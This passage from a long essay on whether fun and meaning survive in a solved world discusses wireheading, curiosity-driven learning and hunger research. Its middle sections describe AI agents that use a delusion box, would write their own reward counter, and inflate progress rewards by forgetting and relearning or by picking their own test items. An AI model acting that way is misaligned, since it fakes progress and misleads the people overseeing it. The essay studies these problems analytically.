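In the mathematician's figures, fun beat bliss only if neglect did more than 4 units of harm. A's pledge restores that harm. If A will be 5 units sadder when B stays at home with the button, the old objection to wireheading applies again, and B should climb. But nobody would have been sad without the pledge. If B succeeds, the world outside B is only as good as it would have been anyway, and if B fails, it is worse. So the pledge can be worth making only if the purpose it was meant to give them is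 good in itself for A or B. Astral Codex Ten calls the scheme gimmicky. A sporting competition that a whole community cares about seems a more natural version.

Entanglement with other people makes a stronger case, because they sometimes care how a thing comes about. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine can't fulfil this wish for them, because she wanted them to do it. The same goes for someone who wants a letter from her brother. If enough people have preferences like these, some human effort is needed even when machines can do everything else, and the world isn't completely solved.

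The reviewers' objections are mostly about how much these five sources are worth. Hammerton points out that Bostrom suggests rich experiences could make up for a lack of meaning but never explains how to weigh one against the other. The mathematician had the same problem with her 10 and her 6. She can add several things from Bostrom's list to the 6, such as the texture of the work and the company of her colleagues, but she can't determine from the list whether the total is more than 10.

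Hammerton also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Deep redundancy would make that impossible. Bostrom answers that a person can also be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why this isn't enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows at least one plausible theory permits a meaningful life in utopia, but doesn't systematically defend that theory against those that rule such a life out.

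Even sport might not survive, according to Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years. A few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training plan, and one of them would lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. If people had artificial bodies, the person with the best body would win. This is a good objection to competitions meant to find out who is best, but it matters less to a striving player, who can enjoy a hard climb even if somebody has already calculated how long it will take her.

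The economist Robin Hanson objects on the blog Overcoming Bias that Bostrom asks what people much like himself would want. Hanson thinks such people are unlikely to remain rich, peaceful and in control for very long, and he expects future creatures to have very different values from ours. He also notes that Bostrom says little about honour, enjoying the lamentations of the conquered, or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. The pleasure of conquest would be hard to provide in a solved world because it requires people to conquer. A game could supply defeated opponents, but their lamentations would probably be insincere.

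Bostrom's five sources are compatible, which may help the mathematician more than a way of weighing them would. If engineers can change human nature, they might be able to make proving theorems feel as good as the button. This would not be wireheading as defined here, because her pleasure would still come from proving theorems and a device would only strengthen it. She would no longer have to give up 4 units of pleasure to do mathematics. A hedonist could still say that the same engineers should now improve the button.

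## Can a desire for novelty be satisfied by a false signal?

Nobody can learn a theorem by pressing a button that produces pleasure. If fun consists of learning, the button might be a poor way to have fun, however much engineers improve the pleasure.

*Complex Novelty* gives an informal version of this theory, in which an activity stays fun while it teaches a person something she doesn't already know. Yudkowsky writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun," and his example is Rubik's Cube. A novice solving her first cube has to discover sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. She may also learn that some positions can't be reached by turning the cube. Her second cube may still be difficult, but those ideas are no longer new, and a larger 4×4×4 cube will probably teach her less than the first one did.

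On this view, problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible. As a person learns, some problems become too easy to interest her, while others that used to be hopeless become very hard but possible. For example, inventing group theory is easier after solving a Rubik's Cube.

This is too narrow as a theory of all fun. A family can enjoy snakes and ladders without learning anything, and one commenter asks Yudkowsky to respect "the sheer human pleasure of doing things" without checking their educational value. Another commenter, a game designer, agrees with Yudkowsky that fun in games is about learning new skills. The theory probably describes one important kind of fun, and the mathematician's year is a good example of it.

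### Counting the bits saved

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned a similar idea into a formula. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. A shorter description is possible only if the data contain some regularity, so finding one means that the learner has understood something. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

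$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h) - C(p_{t+1}, h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations up to time $t+1$, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the learner's old and new methods of compressing it, and $C$ is the length of the resulting description. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010) equates this learning progress with fun.

Suppose the mathematician studies three strings of 1,000 zeros and ones. The first is all zeros, which she can describe from the start in about 20 bits. The second records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. She will always need about 1,000 bits to describe it, because memorising the tosses doesn't help if the description has to contain them.

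The third string also looks random. On the first day she notices that every digit occurs twice in a row, so she needs only 500 digits and perhaps 20 bits for the rule. On the second day she recognises the 500 digits as the beginning of π in binary, and replaces them with a program of, say, 100 bits.

| String | Bits at the start | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
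| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Doubled digits of π | 1,000 | 520 | 120 | 120 | 880 |

The zeros bore her because she already knows the pattern, and the coin tosses bore her because there is no pattern to find. Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that always stays in the dark and one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. The third string is fun for two days, worth 480 bits on the first and 400 on the second. By the third day its description is as short as it will get, so it bores her too.

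When Schmidhuber learned to juggle, he could keep three balls in the air for one second, then two, then four, and in the mirror he saw an "idiotic grin" on his face whenever he made progress. His theory is about this kind of enjoyment, and he explicitly excludes pleasures that don't depend on learning, such as a hot bath on a cold day.

Both methods in the formula have to describe the same history. Otherwise the mathematician could spend the morning on coin tosses, which take 1,000 bits to describe, and the afternoon on zeros, which take 20, and claim to have saved 980 bits without learning anything.

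### Who would use a delusion box?

By this measure, the discovery pill provides no fun because it saves no bits. But a learner might still be satisfied with the feeling it gives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could.

Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and its environment. The box turns each observation $o^e$ from the environment into $o = d(o^e)$, and the agent sees only $o$. The agent chooses the function $d$, so it can make itself see whatever it likes. They compare four agents that differ in what they maximise.

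| Agent | What it maximises | What it would have the box show | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | The maximum reward at every step | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | The shortest series of such observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Something perfectly predictable | Yes |
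| Knowledge-seeking | How much its history rules out about what the environment could be | Nothing that would help | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if we assume that a world without a box would pay the full reward. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

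$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If ordinary life yields 0.5, a probability of two thirds is enough for the agent to use the box. If it yields 0.9, the agent may wait until it is about 91% sure. A pleasant life can therefore delay the agent's use of the box, but an agent that is certain about the box will use it for any improvement.

This agent can change its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it still sees the world as it is. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. A goal-seeking climber would have the box show her the view from the summit, and a prediction-seeking one might choose total darkness. Ring and Orseau think blinding oneself in this way is closer to human drug use.

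The knowledge-seeking agent begins with many hypotheses about its environment and wants observations that will eliminate as many as possible. The box can show it only the output of a program the agent chose itself, so the agent learns nothing from the box except that it exists. The agent learns more from real observations and therefore goes back to them.

Ring and Orseau present this as an informal argument. Strictly speaking, it applies only to an ideal agent that already knows how its environment behaves, though they expect a learning agent to act similarly. "Not consistently" also allows for the agent trying the box now and then to find out how it works.

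If the mathematician is like the knowledge-seeking agent, she has a reason to refuse the discovery pill even if taking it would not make her neglect anyone, because she would learn nothing from it about why the theorem is true.

### Hibbard's agent and his dogs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replies that an agent can avoid the box without being curious. The agents that use the box rate their own observations, whereas Hibbard's agent uses its observations and actions to build a model of the world, then rates the world as modeled.

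He gives himself as an example. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, so he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were. If he watches a film tonight, his observations will be misleading in a sense, but he will use them to update his model of a make-believe world rather than his model of the kitchen.

In his first formal example, an agent scores 1 whenever its action matches a hidden true-or-false variable, and 0 otherwise. It can predict this variable from two visible ones, except for a 1% chance of an unexpected change at each step. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the hidden variable is true, its expected score is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A pure guess scores 0.5 on average, and a nearly certain answer scores almost 1. The box would hide the visible variables and make the agent's estimates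 worse, so the agent doesn't use it.

Hibbard offers examples but no proof that covers all such agents. The design can also fail if the agent cares about the wrong part of its model. If it wants its own reward signal to be high, an accurate model will help it find the delusion box.

A bigger difficulty here is that Hibbard's agent wants accurate observations only because they help it act. When no action can improve the score, better estimates are useless to it. If Hibbard could do nothing for his dogs, he would have no practical reason to avoid a delusion about them, though he might still want to know how they were. He mentions a related exception himself. An agent that has already modelled a deterministic world accurately no longer needs to observe it, so it has no reason to prefer observing to using the box.

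In a solved world, Hibbard's reason for staying out of the box may disappear, but the knowledge-seeking agent still has one as long as there is something to learn.

### The noisy television

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict. In a world with real randomness, static on a television is always unpredictable, so the agent may get stuck watching it forever.

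Schmidhuber had met this problem long before. In 1990 he rewarded his first curious learners in proportion to their prediction errors, assuming that a large error meant there was room to improve. In 1991 he pointed out that such a learner would concentrate on noise, and he rewarded improvement in prediction instead.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, places agents in a small grid world with a noisy tile next to the starting square. Two agents that seek unpredictability stop exploring and watch the tile incessantly. A third, which seeks information about what kind of world it is in, ignores the tile and explores normally. This third agent comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which shows that it does not treat noise as information. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*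 (2015), both types of agent learn well in deterministic worlds, so the difference appears only in worlds with randomness.

An agent has two coins. It knows that coin A is fair and that coin B is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Entropy measures how unpredictable a toss is, while information gain measures how much the agent expects to learn about the coin from the toss.

| | Entropy of the next toss | Expected information gain |
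|---|---|---|
| Coin A, known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin B, fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

An agent that seeks entropy will toss coin A forever, while one that seeks information will toss coin B until it is practically sure which kind of coin it is, and then stop. The first agent's situation resembles wireheading because it gets everything it was built to seek without learning anything, even though nobody has tampered with its senses or its reward.

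Mittal and Gupta (2026) compared such rewards on the same task in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. They trained models on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. There were 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 of pure noise. A scheduler used a reward to decide what to practise next. They changed only the reward, and did 20 runs with each one.

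| What the reward measured | Share of practice spent on noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on a separate test | 21.9% | 0.387 |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 |
| Prediction error on selected features | 17.9% | 0.347 |
| Nothing (practice chosen at random) | 25.0% | 0.376 |
| Nothing (noise excluded in advance) | 0% | 0.391 |

Learners rewarded for prediction error showed the noisy television effect, practicing on noise twice as much as learners that chose at random. Learners rewarded for progress became almost as accurate as those for which the noise was excluded in advance, so curiosity doesn't always lead a learner to fixate on noise.

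However, the learners rewarded for progress still spent over a fifth of their practice on noise, not much less than learners that chose at random. This may be partly because the scheduler always explores a little. Avoiding noise also wasn't enough to make learners accurate. Those in the third row avoided it best but ended up less accurate than those that practised at random.

A learner can also learn something from noise at first. Suppose she believes that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time. With the best code for that belief, she needs about 1.74 bits on average to record each toss. Once she knows that the coin is fair, she needs 1 bit, and no amount of study will reduce this further. Mittal and Gupta prove more generally that random data can reward a learner only until she knows the odds.

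### Cheating on one's own progress

The same paper shows when a reward for progress can be false. Mittal and Gupta give the learner a test that it cannot choose, alter or look at. If $E_t$ is its error on the test after step $t$, each reward is $E_{t-1} - E_t$, and a learner that gets worse receives a negative reward. The intermediate terms cancel when we add up the rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(E_{t-1} - E_t) = E_0 - E_T$$

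In the π example, $480 + 400 = 1{,}000 - 120$. The learner's total reward equals its improvement from beginning to end, so it can't keep collecting rewards without improving.

A learner that loses nothing for getting worse can forget something and collect a reward for relearning it, over and over. In the experiments, ignoring the negative rewards inflated the total in all 20 runs. A learner can also inflate its reward by choosing its own test questions. When Mittal and Gupta scored progress on the material the learner was practising, they overstated its real progress about 40 times. With a fixed test of only 24 items, a learner that trained on those items appeared to improve by 2.39 while it got worse by 1.50 on fresh ones.

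The mathematician could protect herself from these mistakes by asking a friend to pick problems from the library and test her. The discovery pill might make her more confident before the test, but it would not improve her mark.

But the friend's test is useful only if the mathematician cares about her mark. Schmidhuber's learner has one part that compresses the history and another that chooses actions. The second part receives a number for each improvement in compression and tries to maximize the total. If it could write that number itself, it would have no need to improve the compression. The learner is a reward-seeking agent whose reward comes from inside, so Ring and Orseau's argument about such agents applies to it.

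An agent that values knowledge itself would refuse to edit its progress counter, because editing the counter instead of studying would leave it knowing less next year. The defender of Button A withdrew his support for wireheading for much the same reason.

So treating fun as learning doesn't by itself protect anyone from wireheading. It protects the mathematician only if she wants to understand the theorem, not just to have the feeling that comes with understanding.

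### When nothing is left to learn

The sum above also shows that the fun in any fixed body of knowledge is limited. Once the learner has found every regularity she can find, her reward is zero, whatever she does next.

Yudkowsky worries that intelligence makes this happen sooner. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would quickly bore a person, which seems to suggest that a cleverer creature has less fun in total. But by Schmidhuber's measure, learning faster brings the fun earlier without reducing the total, and finding deeper patterns increases the total. A person who notices only the doubled digits saves 480 bits, while the mathematician saves 880. Yudkowsky also thinks people have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do, because a chimpanzee can't understand the Rubik's Cube at all.

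If fun is nothing more than bits saved, and speed doesn't matter, a machine that copied the whole library into the mathematician's brain would give her a lifetime's worth of fun in a second. This would not be wireheading, since she would really know the theorems, but it would hardly be fun, because she would not have done anything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects this technology to spoil learning, because copying would involve no effort and studying the old way would mean pretending that the machine didn't exist. The worry about studying is too pessimistic, as the popularity of crosswords shows, since people enjoy solving them even when they could look up the answers. But the lack of effort in copying is a good objection to defining fun as bits saved.

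Someone who has run out of things to learn could forget some of what they know. If the mathematician forgets that the digits come from π, her description of them grows by 400 bits, then shrinks by 400 when she rediscovers it. By Mittal and Gupta's accounting, she has gained nothing. But forgetting is probably less unpleasant for people than rediscovery is enjoyable, so she might enjoy the same discovery every week for the rest of her life.

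Each time, she really would work out where the digits came from, so her enjoyment would not be a false signal in the way the pill's is. But she would make no progress over her life as a whole, which matters if she wanted to know more than she used to, rather than just to be finding things out. Yudkowsky would be unhappy with the arrangement, since he thinks that a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

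She could instead look for new problems. Yudkowsky doubts that mathematics will run out, and his evidence is the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a simple computer with $N$ internal states can run before it stops. The answers for the first four values of $N$ are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and when he wrote, the best lower bound for the sixth was a number with 2,880 digits. No program can calculate the answer for every $N$, because such a program could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. So there may be no end to the new ideas people would need to find these numbers.

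Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. He also anticipates the complaint that an eternity spent on slightly larger computers doesn't sound like an adventure. One commenter can't see how solving another random mathematical problem is better than turning another table leg.

The commenter has found a weakness in measuring fun by bits saved. A machine could produce puzzles with new arbitrary rules forever, and because each rule would save the solver some bits, she would keep earning reward under Schmidhuber's formula. But Yudkowsky points out that many problems of the same difficulty teach the same lesson, so solving one uses up some of the fun in the others. By his standard, the ten-thousandth puzzle could be nearly worthless even though its rule was new to her.

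If she runs out of lessons as well as bits, she could stop. Nothing in Schmidhuber's formula makes this unpleasant, since a reward of zero is not a punishment. People do find boredom unpleasant, perhaps because of how they evolved, but the formula doesn't imply that.

At this point the knowledge-seeking agent has no more reason to avoid the delusion box than Hibbard's agent does. It stayed out because it could learn more from the world than from the box, and now it can learn nothing from either. If it cared only about knowledge, it would be indifferent between them. But Schmidhuber allows a learner's total reward to be the sum of curiosity and other rewards, and a person presumably has other rewards. If learning adds nothing to her total and the button adds even a little, she gets more reward by pressing the button, unless she can find something else she enjoys as much.

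## Does the desire for fun work as hunger does?

The argument for taking the reward directly compares wanting fun with wanting food. Joseph Butler argued that hunger aims at food, not pleasure, but two desires can aim at different things and still work the same way. Perhaps the desire for fun builds up, hurts until something relieves it, and then stops. If so, fun may be worth having mainly as relief, and anything else that relieved the desire would do as well.

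Hunger and the desire for fun can differ in what starts them, whether they are unpleasant, what ends them, and whether a substitute can end them.

### Deficit, signal and relief

Hunger normally begins with a shortage of energy. When an animal fasts, its blood levels of the hormones leptin and insulin fall, which activates the AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy these neurons, although mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. So a shortage of energy makes an adult mouse eat only if these neurons signal it.

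Betley, Xu and colleagues tested whether this signal is unpleasant in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). They altered the AgRP neurons of mice so that light would switch them on. Well-fed mice then ate two flavours of a calorie-free gel, one of them while the neurons were on, and afterwards liked that flavour less. In another experiment, with 12 mice, light switched on a mouse's neurons whenever it entered one side of a box. Over seven sessions, the mice learned to avoid that side. Hungry mice came to prefer a place where a drug had silenced their neurons.

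Betley and colleagues could not train mice to work to switch these neurons off, although Olds's rats had worked to switch their current on. Well-fed mice did not learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to stop the stimulation, and hungry mice did not learn to do so to silence their neurons. The signal seems unpleasant enough to make a mouse go elsewhere, but much milder than an electric shock.

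Relief matters too. Eleven well-fed mice whose neurons were switched on with light at first pressed a lever for food about as much as eleven hungry mice did. But food could not quiet the neurons while the light kept them on, and over 15 sessions the mice almost stopped pressing. They still ate as much as ever when the food was free, so apparently they were no longer willing to work for food that brought no relief.

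Relief from hunger normally comes quickly. When Betley and colleagues gave food to hungry mice, activity fell in 106 of the 110 neurons they were watching, starting before the first bite. A block of wood also reduced the neurons' activity, but only until the mouse touched it.

Other researchers dispute that the signal is simply unpleasant. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice whose AgRP neurons had been active just before a meal came to prefer the flavour of that meal. A review called *Obesity* suggests that both results may be right, because the activity may be unpleasant when there is no food and rewarding when there is. This fits the ordinary experience that hunger can be rather pleasant an hour before a good dinner, but not when no dinner is expected.

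### Reward as a shrinking deficit

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that what rewards an animal is the reduction of a need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its bodily state and a set point:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

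Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of one bodily quantity, such as glucose or temperature, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $m$ and $n$ control the shape of the function. If a meal changes the bodily state by $K_t$, its reward is the fall in drive:

$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

With one quantity and $m = n = 1$, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 30.

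| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 85 | 115 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 130 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

The hungry animal gets a reward of 30. The animal that starts at 85 gets no reward, because the meal takes it as far above the set point as it was below it. The same meal is a punishment for an animal that is already full.

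People eat dessert even when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus $T$ for very tasty food, and this bonus doesn't depend on the drive. A bite that takes a full animal 2 units past its set point lowers its reward by 2, but if $T = 5$ the net reward is still 3. So even eating is only partly a matter of reducing a deficit, and fun might be more like eating dessert when full than eating dinner when hungry.

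An animal can't increase its total reward by fasting in order to enjoy its food. Falling from 100 to 70 gives it a reward of −30, and the meal that follows only makes up the 30. If the animal values a later reward at 90% of an immediate one, fasting leaves it worse off, since $-30 + 0.9 \times 30 = -3$. More generally, Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts the future gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible over time.

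Golfers do roughly what this animal never would when they create a distance in order to close it. If closing the distance were the only reward, creating it would be an equal loss and nobody would play. But some people skip lunch to enjoy dinner more, so the model doesn't describe everything people do with food either.

The reward has the same form as Schmidhuber's compression progress, with a bodily deficit in place of the length of a description. But a body constantly uses energy, so the deficit returns without any effort by the animal. The same breakfast can be rewarding every morning for a lifetime, whereas a learner who has understood something must find something new or forget what they learned to be rewarded again.

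Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that a bodily system regulates, and they do not claim that it explains fun. They call extending it to novelty and social rewards a key future challenge. Later work has applied the theory to other bodily needs. For example, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt.

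### Puzzles without pay

An experiment with eight rhesus monkeys seems to show that an activity can be rewarding without relieving a bodily deficit. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four of the monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened when they pulled out a pin, undid a hook and lifted a hinged cover. The monkeys got nothing for opening it but worked at it anyway, and after about two weeks they usually opened it within a minute. The other four monkeys, whose puzzles had been left open during that time, did much worse. When the experimenters later put food inside, the monkeys made more mistakes, so food did not simply add to the motivation they already had.

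Opening a latch doesn't replenish anything in the body. But laboratory cages offered very little to do, so the monkeys may have lacked activity. Robert Butler, who worked in the same laboratory, later shut monkeys in a box with a window they could open. The longer they had been shut in, up to about four hours, the more often they opened it. That looks like a deficit building up, even if it couldn't be detected in the blood.

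The psychologist Robert White (1959), in *Motivation Reconsidered*, objected to explaining such results by adding an exploratory or manipulation drive to the list. Hunger comes from a shortage in the body and ends with a particular act, eating. White found neither feature in exploration and play. Animals explore when they have nothing more urgent to do, and in his view, having effects on things satisfies them throughout the activity, not just at the end. He called this motivation "effectance" and thought it had evolved because it makes animals competent.

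White's point about endings is good but easy to overstate. A child is as cross when someone takes her plate away halfway through dinner as when someone interrupts her game. Once she has eaten enough, though, she wants no more food and is content, whereas people enjoying a game often hope it will go on.

### Play on a full stomach

The timing of animal play is also odd if play meets a need. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), the biologist Gordon Burghardt concluded that animals play mainly when they are well fed, healthy and safe. This is partly true by definition, because one of his five criteria for play is that the animal begins it in such a relaxed state. But researchers can also test the claim by counting a specific behavior, such as how often one young rat pins another on its back. Siviy and Panksepp (1985) found that young rats played much less after a day without food.

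There are exceptions. Hall and Bradshaw (1998) found that adult cats played more intensely with toys when hungry, perhaps because playing with a toy mouse is close to hunting.

It is tempting to conclude that play can't be a drive, since hunger suppresses it. But hunger suppresses other drives too. Keramati and Gutkin mention sex as one example, and remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach either. Their formula produces this effect when $n > m > 1$. Take $m = 2$ and $n = 4$. An animal that drinks enough to reduce its water deficit from 2 to 1 gets a reward of 3 if it isn't hungry:

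$$\sqrt{2^4} - \sqrt{1^4} = 4 - 1 = 3$$

If it also has an energy deficit of 3, the same drink is worth much less:

$$\sqrt{2^4 + 3^4} - \sqrt{1^4 + 3^4} \approx 9.85 - 9.06 = 0.79$$

Thirst is certainly a drive, yet here hunger overrides it. So hungry rats' failure to play shows that play is less urgent than food, but not that the desire to play works differently from hunger.

### Rats that had missed their play

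Experiments that keep animals from playing give more direct evidence that the desire to play is like hunger. In *Social Deprivation and Play in Rats* (1980), Panksepp and Beatty kept juvenile rats alone, then put them together in pairs and counted how often they pinned each other. Rats that had been alone played more than rats that had lived in company, and they played less as the session went on. Hungry animals behave in roughly the same way with food.

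A rat kept alone goes without warmth and touch as well as play, so it might have been making up for any of these. Holloway and Suter (2004) therefore separated young rats with wire mesh, which allowed them some company but no wrestling. These rats also played more afterwards, so they seem to have missed playing in particular.

There is strong evidence that the desire for some kinds of play builds up like a need, but it concerns rough-and-tumble play in young rats, and that kind of play is a very small part of what people do for fun. After a year without chess, a person may badly want a game or may have lost interest.

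### Fifteen minutes with a shock button

People with nothing to do often complain of boredom, which may be the human equivalent. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) gave 55 undergraduates a mild electric shock, then left each of them alone for 15 minutes to entertain themselves by thinking. They could press a button to get the shock again. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 of the students did so, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most pressed once or twice, but one pressed 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that being alone with one's thoughts was unpleasant enough to drive many people to shock themselves.

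Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reexamined the same data and disagreed. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 24 never pressed the button. The 42 students' average rating of the shock was 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so they found it barely unpleasant. The students also rated the thinking as somewhat enjoyable. Of the 18 who pressed the button, 14 said they had been curious about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom.

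Wilson and colleagues had started with the same hypothesis as their critics. They reply in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that people did not enjoy deliberate thinking very much, even when they had time to prepare and choose their topics. That may be right, but people would not necessarily accept pain to escape something they enjoy only mildly.

Eder and colleagues then ran four experiments with 254 people, using some shocks that each person had rated as at least slightly painful and some weaker ones.

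| Experiment | People | What they could press for | Shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | The familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or a random one | 88.6% |
| 2 | 59 | The same four, after trying each of them | 79.7% |
| 3 | 34 | No shock, a weaker one, the familiar one or a stronger one | 88.2% |
| 4 | 91 | The familiar shock only, for six minutes | 59.3% |

In experiment 3, people could also press a button that did nothing. Many did, but nearly all of them also shocked themselves, which suggests that they wanted more than a distraction from thinking. In experiment 4, some people had a list of their own pleasant thoughts to help them, others had a list of unpleasant ones, and others had no list. The number who shocked themselves did not differ reliably between these groups, or between men and women across the four experiments.

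Eder and colleagues also count the drop from experiment 1 to experiment 2 as evidence of curiosity, since people who had already tried every shock had less to find out. The drop is weak evidence. Their test seems to treat the 88.6% as exact, although it comes from only 70 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, a drop of this size would occur about one time in ten even if trying the shocks had made no difference.

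The timing of the presses is more informative. In experiment 3, people first pressed a button after about 47 seconds on average, and they pressed most in the opening minutes. If boredom built up like hunger, they should have pressed more as time went on. People who wanted to know what the shocks were like would be likely to press early and then lose interest.

So the shock studies do not show that people left alone soon suffer from a lack of fun. Fifteen minutes may be too short for a lack of fun to cause suffering, just as it is too short for someone to starve.

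### A magic trick or a meal

People will also risk pain to satisfy curiosity about something other than the pain. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) asked people not to eat before the experiment, then showed them pictures of food and short films of magic tricks. After each one, a wheel showed the odds of a gamble. People who accepted it might get the food or learn how the trick worked if they won, but expected an electric shock at the end of the experiment if they lost.

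The 32 people in the first experiment accepted more gambles when they were more curious about the trick or wanted the food more, and the two effects were almost equally strong. A second experiment with 29 people gave the same result. In that experiment, curious people did not estimate their chances any higher, so curiosity probably had not misled them about the odds. Among 61 people in a brain scanner, half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks, curiosity still had an effect, but a weaker one than the desire for food.

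People in the scanner had more activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, when they accepted a gamble than when they refused one, whether the prize was an answer or food. This is some evidence that curiosity and hunger share a mechanism. But the striatum is also active when people anticipate many other kinds of reward, including money, so the shared activity may reflect wanting in general, as distinct from liking, rather than anything specific to hunger and curiosity.

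The experiment's design also brings out a difference between hunger and curiosity. Lau and colleagues had to ask people to go without food to make them hungry, but they didn't have to deprive anyone of magic tricks to make them curious. They produced the curiosity in a few seconds by showing a film of a trick, and the viewers had not lacked an explanation for the trick until they saw it.

Uncertainty seems to start this kind of curiosity. In the lottery experiments of *Curiosity or savouring?*, people could be curious about how much they had won or lost even though they could do nothing to change it. A review, *Anxiety and curiosity in hierarchical models of neural emotion processing*, reports that curiosity about lottery outcomes grew with uncertainty for both wins and losses, and describes curiosity as satisfied once the gap in a person's information closes. An information gap is a kind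 of deficit, and closing it is a kind of relief. But people also seek out such gaps. They buy detective novels, which create uncertainty near the start and resolve it near the end, and they would be annoyed to learn who the murderer is before reading.

### Why selection would reward exploring

Even if hunger and curiosity work differently, they could have the same origin. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, with Jonathan Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat natural selection as a search among possible rewards. Each agent learns during its life from whatever reward $r$ it was born with. Selection takes no account of how much reward the agent collects. It depends only on the agent's fitness $F$, which is a function of its whole life history $h$. The best reward to be born with is then

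$$r^* = \arg\max_r \, \mathbb{E}[F(h) \mid r],$$

where the average is over the environments the agent might find itself in.

This reward can include things that don't contribute to fitness at the time. Suppose an agent lives for 100 days among closed boxes, and its fitness is the number of days on which it eats. Food appears in the boxes only from day 51, and the agent needs 20 days of practice to learn to open them. If it is born finding only food rewarding, it has no reason to practise on empty boxes, so it eats on at most 30 days. If it is born finding opening boxes slightly rewarding too, it can practise during the first 50 days and eat on all of the remaining 50.

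Singh and colleagues simulated a similar world, in which an agent could find food in boxes only during the second half of its life. The agents with the most successful rewards also opened boxes during the first half, when the boxes were empty, which an observer might have called playing.

The simulation shows how selection could produce a reward for exploring, but not that it did so in monkeys or people. The researchers chose which rewards to try, and liking boxes is an advantage only because the agent learns slowly and can't plan ahead. An agent that knew from birth when the food would come and how to open a box would not need to practice.

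In this model, eating contributes to fitness directly and opening boxes only indirectly, but that difference lies outside the agent. The agent finds both rewarding from birth. It doesn't open boxes to get food, which it may never have found in one, and it would go on opening them if they stayed empty for its whole life.

But we can infer little about how the two desires work from their shared origin. Selection presumably also produced disgust, the fear of heights and parents' love for their children, and these are not much like hunger. The formula for $r^*$ doesn't require a reward to have a set point, to hurt when it is missing, or to stop when the agent has had enough.

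### What a substitute can do

The phrase "satisfied by any means" oversimplifies how substitutes for food and water work. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, either into the mouth or through a tube straight into the stomach. The animals that tasted the water started pecking the yellow key, but those with the tube never did. Yet water from a tube does quench thirst, since animals in related experiments stopped drinking after the same total amount, however much of it came through the tube.

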